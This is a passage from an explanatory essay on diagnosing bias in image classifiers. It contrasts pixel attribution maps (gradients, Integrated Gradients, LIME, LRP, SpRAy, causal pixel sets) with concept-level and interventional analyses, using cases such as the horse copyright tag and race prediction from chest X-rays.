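# Explaining model bias by concepts and causes instead of pixel attributions

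## Bias, attribution maps, concepts and causes

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label it has learned, such as "smiling" or "cow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples rather than having a person write them. So when a network makes more mistakes on some kinds of picture than on others, somebody has to work out why. The most familiar tool is a heatmap that marks the pixels that mattered to the output. Other methods use attributes a person can name, such as lipstick or a snowy background, or change something and check whether the output changes too.

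*Bias* here means a systematic dependence of a model's output on an attribute that should not matter to the task. The attribute may be social, such as skin tone, or technical, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. *Reliance* is how much the output changes when only one attribute changes. One can measure reliance, but deciding which attributes should not matter is a judgement about the task. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) make that judgement openly for a classifier that detects smiles. Its output should respond to the shape of the mouth and, all else being equal, not to facial hair.

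Models usually pick up such dependences from their training data. If most photographs of waterbirds have water behind the bird, water predicts the label "waterbird" even though it isn't part of what defines a waterbird. Water is then a *spurious feature*, and a model that uses it takes a *shortcut*. A feature can be spurious in the data without the network using it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcuts fail when the correlation changes, so a classifier that relies on water does worse on a waterbird standing on land. Until then the shortcut is hard to notice, because, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out, high accuracy is equally compatible with a robust model and with one that is "right for the wrong reasons".

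### Whether a model is biased, and what makes it so

Denton and colleagues trained their smile classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes of the face. It was right 89.3% of the time. They then broke its errors down by attribute:

| Faces | Accuracy | Unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | Smiling faces labelled "not smiling" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
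| Lipstick | 90.3% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| No lipstick | 88.3% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Heavy makeup | 90.2% | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 88.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Beard | 88.9% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| No beard | 89.4% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Goatee | 88.6% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| No goatee | 89.4% | 14.7% | 6.7% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have found little. But the classifier errs towards "smiling" for faces with lipstick and towards "not smiling" for faces with a beard. It does not meet equalized odds, a common standard of fairness that requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) lists equalized odds among the main definitions of fairness.

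That largely settles whether there is a disparity, but not what causes it. Lipstick, makeup and the absence of a beard tend to occur together in celebrity portraits, so the eight rows may all reflect a single disparity. The classifier could be responding to lipstick, to bare skin around the mouth, or to neither. The people who wear lipstick in these pictures may smile more broadly, and hold their mouths differently when they aren't smiling. In that case the error rates would differ between the groups even though the classifier did not use lipstick at all.

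Newer audits show the same gap between the two questions. Sony's FHIBE benchmark contains images of nearly 2,000 paid participants from more than 80 countries, and according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her/hers". The detailed annotations let Sony's researchers identify greater variety of hairstyle as a factor. Hairstyle is a better lead than pronouns because it is visible in the image. It is still only a pattern in the results, and confirming it as a cause would require changing the hair while keeping the face the same.

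### How to make an attribution map

An *attribution map* (also heatmap, or saliency map) gives each pixel of one image a score, meant to show how much that pixel contributed to one output. The simplest kind comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ were linear, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight in $w_c$ would tell how important its pixel was. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

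$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A small change to a pixel with a large gradient would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues get one number per pixel by taking the absolute value of the gradient for each colour channel and keeping the largest. The map requires a single backward pass through the network. Because of the absolute value, the map does not distinguish pixels that would raise the score from pixels that would lower it.

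The gradient can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method attributes nothing to $x$, although only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a classifier is already very confident, a little more or less evidence barely changes its output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the evidence behind the prediction.

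Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$ that stands for the absence of any input, usually a black picture. It follows the straight line from baseline to image, in effect fading the photograph up from black, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

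Here $F$ is the network's output and $x_i$ is one number in the image. In the tiny example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in the output. This is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies *completeness*, which means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

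$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Most image classifiers give a black image a score near zero, so the map divides roughly the whole output among the pixels. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

A third method, Grad-CAM, produces a less noisy but less sharp map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the procedure, which uses a late layer of the network. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid of responses to one learned pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

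Different attribution methods can give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions through its choice of baseline, path, perturbation or rule for passing credit backwards. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and a theorem that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

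### A smile classifier whose map lights up the mouth

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A company has a smile classifier that gives one photograph a score of 0.92 for "smiling" and a black image a score of 0.02. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference, 0.90. Suppose that 0.70 of this falls on the lips and the skin around them, so the heatmap is brightest at the mouth. Most developers would find that reassuring, since a smile detector should depend on the mouth.

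But the person in the photograph is smiling, wears red lipstick and has no facial hair, and the same pixels show all three. The network might be using the curve of the lips, as intended, or it might be using their colour or the bare skin where a moustache would be, either of which would be a bias. Completeness guarantees that the attributions account for all of the 0.90, but it gives no way to divide the 0.70 among the smile, the lipstick and the missing moustache, because the method assigns credit by location and the three share a location. Shukla raises the same doubt about a smile classifier, which may depend on the smile or on cues that accompany it, such as gender or lighting.

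A black baseline creates a further problem for facial hair. A pixel that is black in the photograph has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so its score is zero however the network uses it. A pure black moustache would stay dark on the map even if the classifier depended on nothing else.

### Vocabulary and warrant

Critics of heatmaps often conflate two complaints, that heatmaps are about pixels and that they are not about causes. An explanation can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

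*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data features that a model takes in, which for images are pixels, from the concepts in which people want their explanations. A *concept* is an attribute that a person can name, such as "striped", "lipstick" or "snow background".

The second concerns the kind of evidence behind it. One can observe which attributes go along with which outputs, or one can make an *intervention* by setting an attribute, a patch of pixels or a part of the network to a chosen value and seeing how the output changes. Social scientists have long done this with people. In an experiment that Shukla recounts, university faculty received résumés that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and favoured John, so the name must have made the difference.

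*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for distinguishing observation from intervention. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ happens to hold, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ when someone has made $x$ hold. Passive observation alone never yields the second probability, however much data there is.

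The two usually differ because of *confounding*, where two attributes occur together in the data, so that one appears to have the effect of the other. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the standard example of ice cream sales and violent crime. Both rise in hot weather, so closing ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

This could easily happen to the smile classifier, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 200 of 400 unsmiling faces wear lipstick and have no facial hair, while half of the other 200 have facial hair. The classifier ignores lipstick, but wrongly returns "smiling" for 20% of faces without facial hair and 10% of faces with it. It then makes 40 errors on the 200 faces with lipstick (20%) and 30 on the 200 without (15%). This five-point gap is about the size of the one Denton and colleagues measured for lipstick, but lipstick did not cause it.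 Adding lipstick to all 400 faces, or removing it from all of them, would leave the total at 70 errors.

Observational data can sometimes replace the experiment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show how to recover the effect of an intervention by comparing like with like, given a correct account of what causes what and measurements of the right variables. Here that would mean comparing faces with and without lipstick, separately for those with facial hair and those without. The comparison among faces with facial hair is impossible because none in the collection wear lipstick. A generative model can supply combinations of attributes that are scarce in the test set, which Denton and colleagues give as one reason to generate images.

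Vocabulary and warrant together make four combinations, and the smile classifier has an easy example of each:

| | Observation | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pixels** | Compute the gradient for the photograph as it stands. The mouth lights up. | Cover the mouth with a grey patch. The score drops. |
| **Concepts** | Compare scores for faces with and without lipstick. Lipstick wearers score higher. | Remove the lipstick from the photograph and leave the rest alone. See whether the score drops. |

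Sarpong and Commey class gradient methods as associational, as in the top left cell, and say that they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This is debatable, because a gradient is the slope of the network's own function and so does describe what would happen if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients even runs the network on darkened copies of the image. The classification still seems right for questions of bias, which are about features such as lipstick rather than slight changes to a pixel, because a gradient alone does not connect pixels to those features.

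Covering part of a picture with a grey patch is a real intervention. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) credits the technique to Zeiler and Fergus, who recorded the probability of the correct class as the patch covered different parts of the picture. But a patch over the mouth hides the smile, the lipstick and any moustache together, so it can't separate their effects. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that when pixels are altered, the score may fall only because the network has never seen such an unnatural picture.

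Denton and colleagues' table of error rates belongs at the bottom left because it uses concepts such as lipstick and beards but is no more causal than the ice cream figures. The bottom right is the most desirable position. Bjøru and colleagues give a small example with a classifier that sorts celebrities into young and old. Adding glasses to two portraits changed neither classification, but turning the hair grey changed the man's from young to old. Two portraits cannot establish a bias. The causal concept effect, which averages such changes over many images, comes closer. Even this average depends on the edit changing only the hair, and Denton and colleagues found that adding makeup to a generated face often changed the hairstyle too.

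Researchers have defended five views of how to explain an observed bias. Some hold that attribution maps can expose it if people read many of them carefully. Others look for concepts in the activations of the model's internal layers. A third group insists that only changing the attribute in the image shows its effect. A fourth traces the bias to particular components of the network, and a fifth traces it to the training data. They disagree about whether a map of pixels can ever establish which attribute a model used, whether any of these methods can find a bias that nobody suspected, and whether a named concept or an edited image isolates one cause from everything that tends to occur with it.

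## The view that attribution maps can expose bias

Defenders of attribution maps argue that someone who reads many maps will notice when a model depends on the wrong part of the picture, and can then check. Few would claim that a single map can expose a bias. The main attraction of maps is that nobody has to guess the bias in advance. To compare error rates for faces with and without lipstick, someone must first think of lipstick and label it, whereas a map scores every pixel, including those nobody suspected.

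### LIME and the wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that needs only a classifier's outputs. It cuts a photograph into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the photograph with random patches greyed out. After running the classifier on every copy, it fits a *surrogate*, a much simpler model that predicts the classifier's score from the list of visible patches. For images the surrogate is a weighted sum, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. The weights minimise

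$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the altered copy $z$, and $D(x,z)$ is the distance between $z$ and the original photograph $x$. Copies closer to the original count for more, so the surrogate only has to approximate the classifier near $x$. LIME also limits the number of patches with non-zero weights so that a person can understand the result.

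To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used just 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

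They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

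That is a large change, but the study was small and the test was easy. Nearly half of the students had already guessed the answer from ten pictures, and the snow was clearly separate from the animal, which makes a map of patches easy to read. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the explanations.

LIME highlighted patches of background, and the students came up with the word "snow" themselves. That word may not have been exactly right, because the classifier also responded to light backgrounds. The evaluators who scored the answers accepted "snow", "background" or anything equivalent. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches could explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

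### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the horse tag

LIME approximates a classifier from outside. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works through its internal connections. It starts with the score for a label and passes that score back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its share, the *relevance* $R_j$, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

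$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.6 and two neurons in the layer below contributed 2 and 1 to its activation. They receive relevance 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. This resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients, except that LRP needs no baseline.

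*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the method's best-known success. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One is a neural network, and the other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

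The neural network's maps showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps showed it concentrated in the lower left corner of certain pictures, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". The same classifier relied on water to recognise boats and labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

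This kind of error is called the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

This is about as convincing as evidence of a shortcut gets, but the map supplied only part of it. The map highlighted a corner of the photograph, and a person had to recognise the marks there as a copyright tag and discover that other horse photographs had one too. Adding and removing the tag, which is an intervention on a named concept, established its effect. The tag was ideal for this test because it can be cut out or pasted in without changing the horse, whereas lipstick is harder to remove without changing the smile.

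### Clustering the maps of a whole class

A person still had to look at the right heatmaps, and Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that reading them one at a time is slow and expensive. Ribeiro and colleagues had faced the same problem and devised a way to choose a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read, but only for text, because the same words recur across documents while a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

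Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from the same paper as the horse tag, gets around this by comparing whole maps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size (20 × 20 in the main experiment).
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use spectral clustering to divide them into groups.
4. Look for signs of well-separated groups, and have a person inspect the maps and photographs in each.

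The third step puts the links into a matrix $W$, with a 1 wherever two maps are neighbours, and computes $L = D - W$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, the *eigengap*.

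Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs produced four groups. In one, the relevant pixels showed a horse and rider, and in another they showed hurdles and other features of riding competitions. In the remaining two they showed the copyright tag, one group for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape-format. Clustering the photographs or the neural network's maps did not produce this separation, so the groups reflect something about how this classifier uses the pictures.

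A person would see the two tag groups as a single shortcut. SpRAy separated them because it compares where relevance falls, and the tag's position changes with the shape of the photograph. It could also easily group two different attributes together if they appear in the same place.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network required square inputs, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so here too an intervention confirmed the bias seen in the maps. This example is much stronger evidence that attribution can reveal unsuspected biases than examples like the wolves, because nobody had planted the padding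 shortcut or had any reason to look for it.

Later work has made the clusters easier to inspect, but a person still has to interpret them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that people examined the cluster structure by hand in the original analysis. It makes two-dimensional plots from an intermediate result of the clustering that the original analysis did not use, and a person then looks through the plots for unusual groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies SpRAy to handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. The maps fall into two clusters, which the study interprets as classification by colour and by shape. This interpretation is plausible, but it came from people who knew about the colouring. SpRAy can also cluster maps from concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that follows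 chosen concepts inside the network.

The naming step can take specialists considerable effort. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) write in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* that a pathologist using heatmaps must look at all of them, interpret the highlighted areas, and combine these into an idea that makes medical sense. They also distinguish *bias detection*, which tests for a bias that someone has already defined, from *bias discovery*, which finds one that nobody has defined.

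### Attribution-based audits since 2024

Recent audits have extended both uses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models that learn general-purpose features without task labels, including CLIP, which learns to place images and their captions in a shared space. These models don't produce a class score, such as one for "horse", that can be traced back, so they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

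CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original pictures to 80.5% when they inserted the logo into every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself.

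On pictures of fish, however, those two models responded mainly to the people in the photograph. Their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6% on a test set with rebalanced classes and only pictures with people. This comparison is weaker evidence than the logo test, since photographs with people may be harder for other reasons.

PubMedCLIP, a variant of CLIP for medical images, rated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as highly similar because both images had text on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on its features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but on scans from one of its two sources it gave false alarms for 40% of the cases without COVID-19. The BiLRP maps highlighted the text without using any record of which source a scan came from.

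Kauffmann and colleagues also show that attribution can use features other than location. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects whose heatmap put some relevance on irrelevant background. By converting the image into frequencies and back, they could attribute the output to coarse and fine detail as well as to pixels, and most of the unexplained relevance came from very fine detail. When they resized the pictures with a smoother method, which removes such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. The sepia problem is therefore partly a limitation of patches, and different features can get around it, though someone still has to choose them.

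Other audits begin with a suspected attribute, usually a demographic one. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) studies shortcuts based on sex and race in classifiers that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. It uses an atlas to divide the brain into regions and ranks them by Grad-CAM score. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies SpRAy to the same diagnosis without starting from a suspected attribute, and computes an average heatmap for each cluster.

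*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) turns the comparison of maps into a statistical test. It trains three models: the one under audit, one that predicts the sensitive attribute, and a baseline. It then ranks the regions of the image by attribution for each model and correlates the rankings across the dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* does this for individual images, with a baseline trained to be less biased, and then groups the regions that recur. Its central measure is a partial correlation, which asks how far the audited model's map agrees with the sensitive-attribute model's map once one has removed what the baseline explains. The standard formula is

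$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

where $T$ is the audited task model, $A$ the attribute model and $B$ the baseline. This is a sensible precaution, because two models may highlight the same region for innocent reasons. But it can also hide a bias. Take the invented smile classifier, a lipstick detector and a less biased smile classifier, all of which highlight the mouth. If $r_{TA} = 0.8$, $r_{TB} = 0.9$ and $r_{AB} = 0.85$, the partial correlation is only about 0.15. The smile classifier could rely heavily on lipstick and still pass. The test has a much better chance with a shortcut that has a region to itself, like the horse tag.

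### Causal sets of pixels

In the horse and truck examples, attribution suggested a cause and a separate experiment tested it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) builds the intervention into the explanation, starting from a formal theory of what it means for one event to cause another. Under its definition, an explanation must be sufficient for the output, include part of an actual cause of it, and contain nothing superfluous. The paper proves that if no pixel influences another, and some change to the pixels would change the label, the requirement about causes follows from the other two. It is then enough to find a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the label.

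An image can have several such sets. For a picture of a cat, the ears and nose might be enough, and so might the tail and hind paws. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, distinguish four kinds of set:

| Set | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficient | A minimal set that keeps the original label when one masks everything else |
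| Necessary | A minimal set that changes the label when one masks it and leaves everything else |
| Complete | A minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary |
| Adjustment | The further pixels that bring a complete set to the model's original confidence |

Finding these sets exactly would take far too long, since in the worst case it means trying every subset of the pixels. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) approximates them with a tool called ReX, which needs only the classifier's labels. ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles, masks them in every combination and records which combinations keep the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself to keep the label gets a *responsibility* of 1, and one that is enough only together with one other gets ½. ReX then cuts the responsible rectangles into four again, and continues until the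 pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. Because the result depends on the first cut, ReX repeats the process from, say, 20 random starts and averages the scores. It then adds pixels to a blank image, highest score first, until the original label returns.

To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler add pixels to a blank image and mask the same pixels in the original, until the classifier gives the label to the first image and no longer gives it to the second. They can also require a minimum confidence. They find the adjustment pixels last. The procedure takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a common image classifier.

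The answers depend a good deal on the kind of set. Sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, but matching the model's original confidence took about 53%. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full picture. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete set, the label changed to "toilet seat". Sufficiency can also be fragile. In a picture of a ladybug, adding a few more of the original pixels to a sufficient set changed the label to "eft", a young newt. An auditor who saw only the small sufficient set could easily misjudge what the model normally uses.

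These explanations are causal in the simple sense that someone masks pixels and checks whether the label changes. They leave out meaning, because the only variables in the causal model are the pixels and the output. Chockler and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that a classifier works on data, "not over what the image represents", and that covering one pixel does not alter its neighbours. Chockler and Halpern were less sure, and left possible causal connections between pixels for future work.

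Kelly and Chockler say explicitly that they do not claim causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds. Models can use cues that people would not recognise, and a tiny sufficient set may not resemble anything recognisable. For the smile classifier, it might be a sliver of the lower lip. Masking everything else would prove that the sliver is enough for the label "smiling", but would not show whether the classifier is using its curve or its colour.

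## What an attribution map leaves undetermined

An attribution map has one number for each pixel, or at most one for each colour channel. The curve of a lip and its colour involve the same pixels, so the map cannot show how much each influenced the model. A sharper map would not help, because it would still not have separate numbers for shape and colour.

### Attributes that share pixels

A toy example makes the problem exact. Shrink the mouth to two pixels, with redness $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. One classifier looks for a shape, and needs both pixels to be red at once, as they would be if the curve of a lip ran through them. Another looks for colour, and adds up redness wherever it finds it:

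$$f_{\text{shape}}(a,b) = ab, \qquad f_{\text{colour}}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

In a photograph where both pixels are fully red, both classifiers give a score of 1. For both classifiers, the gradient is 1 for each pixel, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel ½. Each method therefore gives the two classifiers the same map. But turning one pixel black lowers the shape classifier's score to 0 and the colour classifier's only to ½.

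Covering a pixel tells these two classifiers apart only because the example is so small. In a real image, a patch over the mouth hides both the smile and the lipstick. Separate maps for the red, green and blue channels don't help much either. Red lips stand out from the skin in the same channels that carry the lipstick's colour, so the same pixel values still contain evidence of both the smile and the lipstick.

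Few social attributes occupy their own region of the image the way the horse tag did. Age, skin tone, makeup and expression all appear on the same face.

### Attributes that have no location

Blur, graininess, exposure and colour balance affect a whole picture. Skin tone covers a smaller area, but that area includes the cheeks, forehead and chin, where nearly all other facial attributes also appear. If a smile classifier relied on skin tone, its map might highlight the cheeks, and a developer would probably assume it was detecting the way cheeks rise in a smile. Blur could be even more misleading because it is most visible at edges. A classifier that relied on sharpness could have a map that traces the outlines of objects, much like the map of a classifier that recognises those objects.

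Heatmaps also make diffuse evidence look weak. Suppose the overall tint of a photograph accounts for 0.80 of the smile classifier's score of 0.90, and a small tag of 500 pixels accounts for the other 0.10. The tint's share, spread over all 224 × 224 pixels, is about 0.000016 per pixel, and the tag's is 0.0002. The tag is about twelve times as bright on the map, although the tint contributed eight times as much to the score.

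### Race in chest X-rays

In the best-known real case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe cannot be determined from an X-ray. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The networks reached 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from three collections, and 0.91 to 0.98 on collections they had not been trained on.

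Predicting race is not a bias when race is what the network is supposed to predict. But a network that diagnoses disease could use the same signal as a shortcut, and nobody knew what the signal was. Gichoya and colleagues tried to find it by testing likely explanations and by damaging the images:

| Test | AUC | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 | No image |
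| Predict race from age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | No image |
| Clip the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density | 0.945–0.96 | Retrained |
| Shrink the images, but to no less than 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 | Retrained |
| Add noise | 0.74–0.80 | Original |
| Blur | 0.64–0.72 | Original |
| Cover the regions that the saliency maps highlighted | 0.67 or more | Original |

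Networks still predicted race from X-rays after filtering had removed the coarse structure, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, describes how the team made Grad-CAM heatmaps for random cases and had five radiologists look at them. The team then covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and ran the original network again. The published paper calls the maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions. This is slightly too dismissive. The network's performance fell from about 0.98 to as low as 0.67, which suggests either that the highlighted regions mattered a good deal or that the rectangles themselves confused the network. (The early version had reported a much smaller fall, to no less than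 0.86.) In either case, the maps did not show what about those regions indicated race.

Banerjee and colleagues also divided each X-ray into nine squares. They report an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from others, whichever square they removed. With only one square, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle to 0.88 for the top middle. Because they trained a new network for each test, the results show that most parts of the image contain information about race, but not that the original network used all of it. A network given the whole image could rely on only one cue.

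Later work has explained part of the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced nearly 300,000 X-rays to the proportion of pixels at each shade of grey. Decision trees could still predict race from these proportions with an AUC of 0.77. An attribution map could not locate this cue, because shuffling the pixels would leave it unchanged.

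The shades may differ partly because hospitals do not image everybody in the same way. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take and process an x-ray affect race prediction. Correcting for those settings, without using race, also reduced a known bias in which diagnostic models miss more disease in underserved groups. This is better evidence than any of the maps provided, because Lotter tested a possible cause by adjusting for it. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker race prediction and attributes it to known confounders.

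Others have looked for attributes that people can name. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) proposes the position of the collarbones as one candidate. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier, selected the X-rays it had confidently classified as White or Asian, and used a system of vision and language models to describe how the two sets differed. The main differences were in medical devices, such as the position of an implanted port's tip, and in how normal the lungs looked. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the classifier may not have used the differences they found, and nobody tested whether removing the ports from the images changed its predictions.

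Even if a diagnostic network's features contain information about race, the diagnosis may not depend on it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC for predicting race was only 0.64, and 0.62 on images from another hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced it to 0.57, but the diagnostic AUC on the other hospital's images also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70.

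*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes a disparity that an attribution map could miss. None of its 299 chest X-ray models had a significant racial difference in AUC in either of two hospitals. But with one decision threshold for all patients, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 259 models in one hospital and 140 in the other. A heatmap divides up the score of one image, so it does not explain why healthy patients of one race have scores above the threshold more often than healthy patients of another.

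### The impossibility theorem

Even when the question is about a single pixel, its score on the map may not answer it. Take two models with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

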